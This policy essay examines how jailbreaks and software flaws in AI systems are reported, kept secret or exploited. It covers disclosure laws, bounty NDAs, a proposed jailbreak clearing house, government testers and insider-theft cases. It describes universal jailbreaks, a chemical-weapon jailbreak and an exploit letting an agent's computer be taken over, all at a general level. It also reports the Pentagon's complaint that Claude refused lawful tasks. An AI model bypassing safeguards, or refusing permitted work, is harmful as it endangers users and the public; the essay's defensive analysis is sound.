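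Cary and Del Rosso also found that the industry ministry must share the mandatory reports with the police ministry and a national emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. This shows that intelligence officers can see the reports, though not that they use them to attack anyone. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were exploiting more previously unknown flaws, and called the new rule the likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft relied on less than a year of data.

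The 48-hour limit is one reason the length of an early warning matters. A firm with two weeks' notice and a duty to report would have to tell the government roughly 12 days before the patch. With six hours' notice, it could wait until the patch was public and still meet the deadline. Even if it reported immediately, the government would gain only a few hours and a general description.

### The European Union's duty

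Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies to report flaws to governments. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting system was running. The requirement applies to manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU and, to a more limited extent, to organisations that support open-source software.

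According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. The warning goes to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold.

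Researchers can reasonably object that this tells too many people too early. For a product on sale throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA may learn of a flaw that nobody can fix yet. Any of them could leak it, and the reporting system would attract hackers. A member state's intelligence service might also want to see the reports.

The law limits these risks in several ways. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the 72-hour notification as general information and an initial assessment, which is much less useful to an attacker than working code. In exceptional circumstances, the first national team to receive a report may delay sharing it with the others. Most importantly, the duty to report begins only when someone is already exploiting the flaw, so at least one attacker would know about it before any leak. A leak could still do a lot of harm if it led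 many more attackers to exploit the flaw.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Discovery of a flaw | Discovery that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives it first | A government ministry | A national emergency team and ENISA |
| Who may see it next | The police ministry, the national response centre and its partners | Emergency teams in other member states |

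The European deadline is shorter, but the Chinese rule is a much bigger problem for testing. When a tester finds a new flaw, normally no attacker is using it, so European law lets the maker repair it without telling any government. Under the Chinese rule, the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the flaw, even if no attacker is using it.

AI developers could ask testers the same question that Microsoft asks its partners, but it is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a flaw under either law. A testing firm might therefore answer honestly that it has no such duty, then acquire one if a regulator later decides that jailbreaks count. The firm's contract should require it to tell the developer if that happens, so that the developer can at least stop sending it anything new.

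### Where people can report a jailbreak

*From bugs to bypasses*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far software disclosure methods can be adapted to AI safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak often still has difficulty telling the system's maker, which is the first step in coordinated disclosure.

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They searched the companies' websites and the main bounty platforms, and found that 36% of the companies had no public way to report a flaw of any kind. Another 40% ran a bounty programme, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying for them.

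The leading developers do better than the 36% figure suggests. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The bigger problem for safeguards is that few policies cover jailbreaking. Piao and colleagues found that only 27% treated it as within scope, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The survey dates from 2025, so individual policies may have changed.

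In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found much the same among the largest developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user could complain about a particular answer but could not describe the method that produced it.

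SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but even an isolated case is a serious failure, because the company learned nothing from a tester who had reported the flaw as it asked.

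A company may also prefer not to have such a report on file. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a record of known risks could help people sue a developer for negligence. Researchers face legal risks too, because looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith. That promise may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

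Anthropic has opened one channel closer to ordinary software disclosure. After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks for that model from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It also worked with other companies on a common scale for rating how severe a cyber jailbreak is.

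Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still go through Anthropic's closed bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. A better justification is that defenders can often repair a computer system after an attack, but nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon. Evidence that such a jailbreak works may also be dangerous, since it can contain the instructions the safeguard was meant to withhold.

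### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty agreement cover jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's cover all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. Unlike an ordinary embargo, neither has a fixed end. The argument for such terms is that a published jailbreak can spread within minutes, long before the developer has fixed the flaw, and that attackers may try it on another company's model even after a fix.

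But the fact that a jailbreak can work on several companies' models is also the best argument against these agreements. A tester who reports the jailbreak to one company may not be allowed to warn the others, so people who could repair it don't learn about it, while attackers can still discover it.

Another example with invented numbers compares telling one developer with telling all of them. A jailbreak works on four developers' models, each developer has an 80% chance of repairing it if told, and attackers have a 30% chance of finding it unaided. The loss is 1 for each model that attackers can then misuse.

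- If only one developer hears about it, an average of 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 models stay vulnerable, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96.
- If all four hear about it, an average of 0.8 models stay vulnerable, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Telling the other three developers therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.72, but it also adds three places where the flaw could leak before the repairs are ready. If a leak exposed all four models, the loss would be at most 4, so sharing is worthwhile as long as the total chance of a leak is below 0.72 / 4 = 18%, or about 6% for each extra developer. The chance is probably lower than that for a competitor's security team, which has a similar secret of its own to protect. Sharing is less worthwhile if the other developers rarely repair the flaws they hear about.

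These agreements may also drive away testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe complaints on the forum Hacker News that participants in an OpenAI bounty programme would have to stay silent even if the company rejected their report. They also quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. Some people who refuse will keep their jailbreaks to themselves and others will post them online, though we can't tell from forum comments how many do either.

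The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful replies secret. They want testers to be able to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers. This would keep secret most of what an attacker could use, but a developer could no longer hide that its safeguard had failed.

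Even a general description of a flaw can be harmful, as the remark about a coming PHP bug showed. If a repair has failed or will take a long time, the announcement should probably state that a serious jailbreak exists and how long the developer has known about it, but leave out what kind of method it uses. That would still put pressure on the developer but give attackers very little help.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

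Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would verify the identity of people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how quickly each developer fixes its models.

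This would solve several of the problems above. A tester would need to make only one report and would not have to work out which other models share the weakness. A developer could not suppress the report or be the only judge of how serious the flaw was. Published repair times would be especially useful, because the value of testing depends heavily on how many reported flaws a developer fixes.

However, a clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, many of them unrepaired. It would be one of the field's most attractive targets for theft, and its employees would know more about defeating safeguards than almost any tester. It could reduce the danger by deleting the details of a jailbreak once all affected developers had confirmed a repair, and by giving each employee access to only some of the reports. It would also need to operate where no law could force it to hand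 over its files early, or at least it would need to tell developers about any such law.

The proposal to notify everyone at once deserves more caution than the rest. To avoid teaching companies how to defeat their competitors' safeguards, the clearing house could test a jailbreak on each model itself and tell each developer only about its own weakness. A developer could still try the jailbreak on its rivals' models, but it would not be given a list of the vulnerable ones. Governments can't repair a company's model, so they could at first get a warning without the method, as Microsoft's restricted partners do. A government that hosts its own copy of the model, or whose experts are helping with the repair, would need more detail.

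AI developers also need fewer early recipients than Microsoft does, because when they run the model themselves, they don't have to wait for customers to install a repair. For most jailbreaks, the only outsiders who need the details are developers whose models have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement among its members to share information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use it. Disclosure is harder for models that run on customers' own machines, because everyone who runs a copy needs to hear about the repair.

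In July 2026 researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, took a small step towards a clearing house by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Testers can use it when a developer has no reporting channel, and CERT/CC has almost four decades of experience in handling embargoes.

FLARE-AI can't make a developer respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that it depends on companies choosing to take part. It could also lead to more people knowing about flaws that nobody is fixing. Maintainers of open-source software have not fixed most of the flaws reported to them in bulk, and AI tools can now produce jailbreaks in large numbers too. If FLARE-AI forwards every report it receives, developers may ignore most of them. Someone would have to confirm and rank the reports first, which takes skilled staff.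 The tool doesn't provide them, but a properly funded clearing house could.

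## Governments that both repair and exploit flaws

A clearing house for jailbreaks would have to decide how much to tell governments, which can either report a flaw to the product's maker for repair or use it to break into someone's computer. Officials call this choice an equities decision because several agencies have an interest, or equity, in the outcome. Some agencies, such as the NSA, do both jobs. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps companies and the public protect themselves.

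### How Washington and London decide

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw for repair or keep it to exploit through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which began under President Obama. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about lost government hacking tools that attackers had since used around the world.

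Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. No company or outside expert has a seat. The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, submits it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
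2. The other agencies have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement among themselves, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible.
5. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board weighs four groups of considerations. The first is defensive and includes how many people use the product and how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The other three are the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations; the possible damage to relations with companies; and the effect on relations with other countries. The charter doesn't say how much weight each group should get, so two boards could apply it honestly to the same flaw and decide differently.

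If a partner agreement or a sensitive operation restricts disclosure of a flaw, the agency tells only the board's chair about it, not the full board. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the exceptions involved, and wanted every flaw to go through the process. If the exceptions cover contracts with companies that sell exploits, an agency could create one by promising the seller to keep the flaw secret.

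In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure doesn't show whether the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the undisclosed ones were. A later government report counted 39 disclosures in the 2023 financial year, including ten flaws that the review board had considered in an earlier year. It didn't give the number of flaws that the government was still keeping secret.

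In 2018, GCHQ published a description of how Britain decides whether to disclose flaws. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, a technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee share the work. They consider how the risk could be reduced, how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, and how much danger Britain and its allies would face if it stayed secret. They review each decision within 12 months. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said that GCHQ discloses flaws by default and "there has to be a very good reason not to".

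Levy also defended putting the NCSC inside an intelligence agency. If the two were separate, Levy argued, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This argument is reasonable for flaws that spies find, but weaker for flaws that a company's testers would report to the NCSC for repair, because in that case the connection gives the spies a say they wouldn't otherwise have.

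### EternalBlue and "nobody but us"

An agency has a better case for keeping a flaw secret if no adversary could use it. American officials call such a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that can be exploited only with four acres of supercomputers.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. Anyone who had a copy could run it on ordinary equipment. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

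| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft released a patch for the flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, began locking people's files and demanding payment |
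| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program that also used EternalBlue, began to spread from Ukraine |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. ITPro cites an estimate that it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

Former NSA employees told the *Post* that EternalBlue had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. The agency's defenders can also point out that the victims hadn't installed a patch released two months before WannaCry. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it first found it, far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable in 2017.

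An agency can also lose its monopoly on a flaw without a theft. Someone else may find the flaw independently, and the chance of this over five years is about 26% at the yearly rate that Ablon and Bogart measured. A target may also copy an exploit when the agency uses it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

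Someone else can take over a weakness even when exploiting it requires a secret key. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its products. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in them. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the generator's fixed point Q with another, presumably one whose matching secret the intruder knew.

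White House cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce said the government had to guard flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard their weapons (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2017). But a thief can copy an exploit and leave the original in place, so the theft may be harder to notice than that of a missile. The review board also considers flaws one at a time, while a thief who gets into an agency's archive can take all of them at once.

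A jailbreak would be very hard to keep as a NOBUS ("nobody but us") flaw. Using one takes no special equipment, and it may be short enough to memorise. If an agency uses it on a model hosted by the developer, each use also sends a copy to the developer's servers.

### Britain's Huawei testing centre

An intelligence agency can also oversee the search for flaws in equipment from a company it distrusts. British telephone companies began buying network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where engineers examined its products and source code for the British government.

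Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearance. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the arrangement but gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior managers. It also set up an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy and members from government and the telephone companies. Auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

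The centre found many flaws. The board's 2019 report described one product with 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, some badly out of date. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them. For years the centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it examined matched the software running in British networks. This was the authentication problem again, and it arose even though the centre's engineers were cleared and had the full source code.

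The engineers' findings went to the telephone companies so they could manage the risk, and to Huawei so it could make repairs. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the telephone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed those flaws in Britain but introduced another major problem while doing so.

GCHQ had a real conflict of interest, because a flaw in Huawei's equipment could give it access to networks in many other countries. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published leaked documents showing that the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to spy through equipment that the company sold abroad. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre's findings for spying.

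The centre's staffing gave some protection against either side concealing flaws. Huawei's own employees found the flaws, so GCHQ would have struggled to keep one from Huawei for long. Huawei couldn't hide them either, since GCHQ and the telephone companies also saw the findings. But reporting flaws to Huawei had a drawback, because after September 2021 China's reporting rule required the company to tell the Chinese government within 48 hours about flaws in its products, including those that British networks were still using.

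In July 2020 Britain ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, but not because of the findings. The NCSC had advised that it could no longer vouch for products Huawei made after new American sanctions forced it to change its chip suppliers.

An AI testing body could adopt mixed reporting lines. If a model's developer and a foreign government both receive every finding at the same time, neither can suppress one without the other noticing. The centre's record also suggests that years of skilled testing may find many flaws and still leave the customer without much confidence in the product.

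### What AI developers give government testers

AI developers give friendly governments deeper access to their safeguards than they give almost anyone else. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave the two agencies unprotected models, safeguard designs and live classifier scores, and let them attack prototypes before deployment. It was in daily contact with them at critical times.

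OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and in the model GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI:

- unpublished prototypes of the safeguards;
- helpful-only models;
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that watch for misuse; and
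- the option of switching off some safeguards, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which variously led it to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain classifiers. AISI thought the safeguards became much stronger. By the end, anyone looking for a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they found one. The ban system was off during the tests, so AISI could continue past the point where a real attacker would have lost their account.

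CAISI looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and found two new ones. At first it thought nobody could exploit them, but it then found a method that worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says CAISI reported the flaws immediately and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

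Few findings would be more attractive to an intelligence agency than these flaws, which might have let spies into the accounts of anyone who used the agent. CAISI's quick report of them is therefore the best public evidence that a government tester will disclose flaws that its own government could have exploited. But this is only one case, described by a company with good reason to present the partnership favourably, and nobody outside government could know about a finding that a tester had kept back.

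Anthropic similarly redesigned its safeguard after government testers found a universal jailbreak. In the simple model used earlier, f is the chance that the developer fixes a reported flaw. It was high for both companies, which makes testing by a possible adversary worthwhile. The government's testers had also learned how each new version worked, so d, the number of further flaws they might find for themselves, was probably high too.

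### The agreements of 2026 and the executive order

MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first American testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Many of them advise CAISI through the TRAINS task force. The NSA was a member of TRAINS when the government created it in November 2024.

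On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a more formal role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

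The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states it creates no licensing requirement. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, insider risk and how the government uses the models, but leaves officials to write them. Those rules could include a ban on keeping jailbreaks, but the order doesn't require one.

Early access also raises an equities question about other companies' software. A covered model is by definition good at finding flaws, so an agency could spend the 30 days using it to collect flaws in that software. Under the 2017 charter, the agency should submit them for review. The board would have good reason to disclose them quickly, because other people will probably find many of them once they can use the model.

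The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws, working with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said the clearing house had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. It runs on a system that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

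Gold Eagle could help check the many AI-generated reports and decide which flaws to fix first. Its stated purpose is repair, but one of its founders is an agency that also exploits flaws, and the order doesn't forbid that agency from using a report before the patch is ready. A company deciding whether to submit an unpatched flaw would want to know who can read the report. Companies in China face the same question about their government's database, but they must report flaws, whereas reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary.

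### Whether a government tester must report a jailbreak

No published American or British rule seems to require a government tester to tell the developer about a jailbreak. The executive order covers software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention jailbreaks. NIST says its agreements support information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products, but it hasn't published the agreements, which may well contain a duty to report. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states that the institute works to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Keeping a jailbreak secret might help governments understand the risks, but it would defeat the purpose of helping developers.

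The American equities process may not cover jailbreaks. Its charter deals with weaknesses that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it excludes cases where someone merely misuses a device's available features. Talking a model into giving dangerous instructions is arguably that kind of misuse. If jailbreaks fall outside the process, an agency could keep one secret without asking the board. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, however, are much more like ordinary vulnerabilities.

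Anthropic has publicly promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, but the government has published no such commitment in return.

Both countries put their main AI testers in civilian departments, but neither keeps them entirely apart from intelligence work.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Main tester | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | AISI, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
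| Agency that helps companies defend networks | CISA, which is separate from the NSA, though the NSA also does defensive work | NCSC, which is part of GCHQ |
| Known links between AI testing and intelligence | Evaluators from across government can take part, and the NSA decides which models are covered | AISI works with the NCSC, and GCHQ's director advised the task force that became AISI |
| Published duty to report jailbreaks to developers | None | None |

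The NSA has a bigger published role in AI testing than GCHQ does, although the American system looks more separate on paper because CISA and CAISI both sit outside the intelligence agencies. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch out of the agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive branches in 2016, then set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

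Britain's connections are less formal and so harder to judge. No published rule prevents an AISI researcher from describing a jailbreak to a colleague at GCHQ, or from taking a job there.

A developer can ask for more protection than either country's public rules provide. The testing agreement could list the agencies whose staff may take part, require government testers to report every finding within a few days, and bar them from sharing a working method with other agencies until the developer has repaired the safeguard. The developer would struggle to enforce these terms against an intelligence agency, but officials who broke them would at least know they were breaking a written promise.

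### When a government would want to keep a jailbreak

An intelligence agency can usually get help from a model made in its own country without a jailbreak. It can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, or download a model and remove the safeguards itself.

An agency would find a jailbreak more tempting in some situations. It might want to use a foreign company's model, whose developer would never supply an unprotected version. It might want to use a flaw in an AI agent against the people who rely on it, in which case keeping the flaw secret would be about as valuable as it is for other software. Or it might want its own country's model to do something the developer has forbidden.

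In the first situation, the developer's own government may be the one at risk. To an American company, AISI is a friendly tester, but Britain has its own intelligence interests. The reverse is true when CAISI tests Chinese models, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. If CAISI found a valuable flaw in an agent built on a Chinese model, it would have the same choice GCHQ had with Huawei's equipment, but without the developer's employees present, as Huawei's were.

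### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government openly tried to remove a developer's limits on how it could use the developer's AI. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

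Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court record. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's wording, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 law meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also designated the company under a second law.

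The government argued that it couldn't depend on a product whose maker might stop it working. An official pointed out in a memo that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and that one of the company's executives had raised questions after a contractor used Claude for a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

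Some of this argument is strong even for people who agree with Anthropic's limits. A refusal during an operation could get soldiers killed, and elected governments usually decide how their armed forces fight. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. On that view, the dispute was about who should decide how the military may use Claude.

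Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It said it had no back door or remote switch to disable Claude. It had also stated its limits openly in a contract, and the department could have bought another company's model. Anthropic also pointed out that the department was contradicting itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the department wanted Claude for up to six more months while it banned contractors from using it.

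The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the second law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real reason to expect sabotage, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In an earlier ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin cited the department's own records, which gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.

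In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government disliked.

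On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

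The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its limits shows how a friendly government could come to want a jailbreak, though nobody has accused the Pentagon of using one to get round them. Other parts of the same government test Claude's safeguards and know some ways past them. If a department kept using a model that refused tasks its lawyers considered legal, officials might not think of a jailbreak as misuse.

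The government's complaint is also partly about verification. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Defense Department to check the way it checks hardware. Anthropic's assurance that it had no remote switch didn't resolve the concern, because the company could change Claude's behaviour when it trained the next version. The appeals court observed that the department could hardly keep using an old version forever. Independently testing each new version on the tasks the military needs would address some of this concern. It would not show whether Anthropic might refuse to renew a contract, and it would give military testers detailed knowledge of what Claude refuses to do.

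Anthropic let American officials test Claude Fable 5 before its release in June, even though the company's dispute with the government was still in court. After the government restricted that model, the company promised officials early access to its next ones.

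## Screening and supervising the people who test

An honest testing firm or government agency may still employ someone who sells what they learn. The employer can choose its staff carefully, watch them while they work, and deter leaks afterwards with contracts and the threat of prosecution. Recent cases in the security industry give some idea of how well these precautions work.

### The head of Trenchant

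Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, builds exploits and sells them to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. According to the security newsletter Zero Day, a judge sentenced him to the 87 months in February 2026 and later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, in addition to $1.3 million under his plea agreement.

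Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams had himself been a tester early in his career. He worked at Australia's counterpart to the NSA, on a team that searched products such as firewalls for hidden flaws before the government used them on classified networks.

Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no connection to the internet. This protected them from outside hackers but not from Williams, who was a "super user" and could see everything on the network, including the activity logs. He copied the code onto a portable hard drive. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) adds that he removed anything pointing to himself or the company before sending it.

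In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of Trenchant's code. The company began an inquiry, which Williams oversaw. It fired one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything. Williams sold another exploit while the FBI was investigating. In August 2025 agents confronted him with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, including payments for later support. He could earn more by finding a way around any patch that stopped an exploit from working. The broker was therefore paying for his knowledge as well as the files.

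### Negotiators who helped the extortionists

DigitalMint negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of companies whose files have been locked. From April 2023, one of its negotiators, Angelo Martino, secretly told the BlackCat gang how much his clients were prepared to pay, in return for a share of the ransoms. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that five clients paid a total of $75.3 million. One of them, a hospitality company, offered $1 million during the talks but eventually paid nearly $16.5 million.

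Martino also carried out ransomware attacks with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed responses to cyberattacks at the security firm Sygnia. They extorted about $1.2 million from one victim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026 to conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion, and in July a judge sentenced him to 70 months. Martin and Goldberg pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received four years each.

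Like testers, these men had learned their clients' weaknesses in confidence. Martino could pass on the limit of an insurance policy in one short message, without copying any files, and a jailbreak can be just as easy to pass on.

DigitalMint found out in April 2025, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation. According to The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*, DigitalMint now holds all negotiations on platforms that keep a log, and one of its founders oversees them. The log would probably not have exposed Martino, because he talked to the gang through a separate channel and DigitalMint could already read the official negotiations. The founder's oversight may be more useful, since someone who compares results might notice that one negotiator's clients always pay close to their limits.

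### Bug reports sent in twice

HackerOne, the bounty platform that helped Anthropic test its classifiers, passes researchers' reports of flaws to the companies affected. In 2022 an employee who had started work on April 4 read other people's reports, reported the same flaws to the companies under a false name, and collected some of the bounties. According to HackerOne's founder Alex Rice, quoted in The Stack (2022), reading such reports was central to the employee's job.

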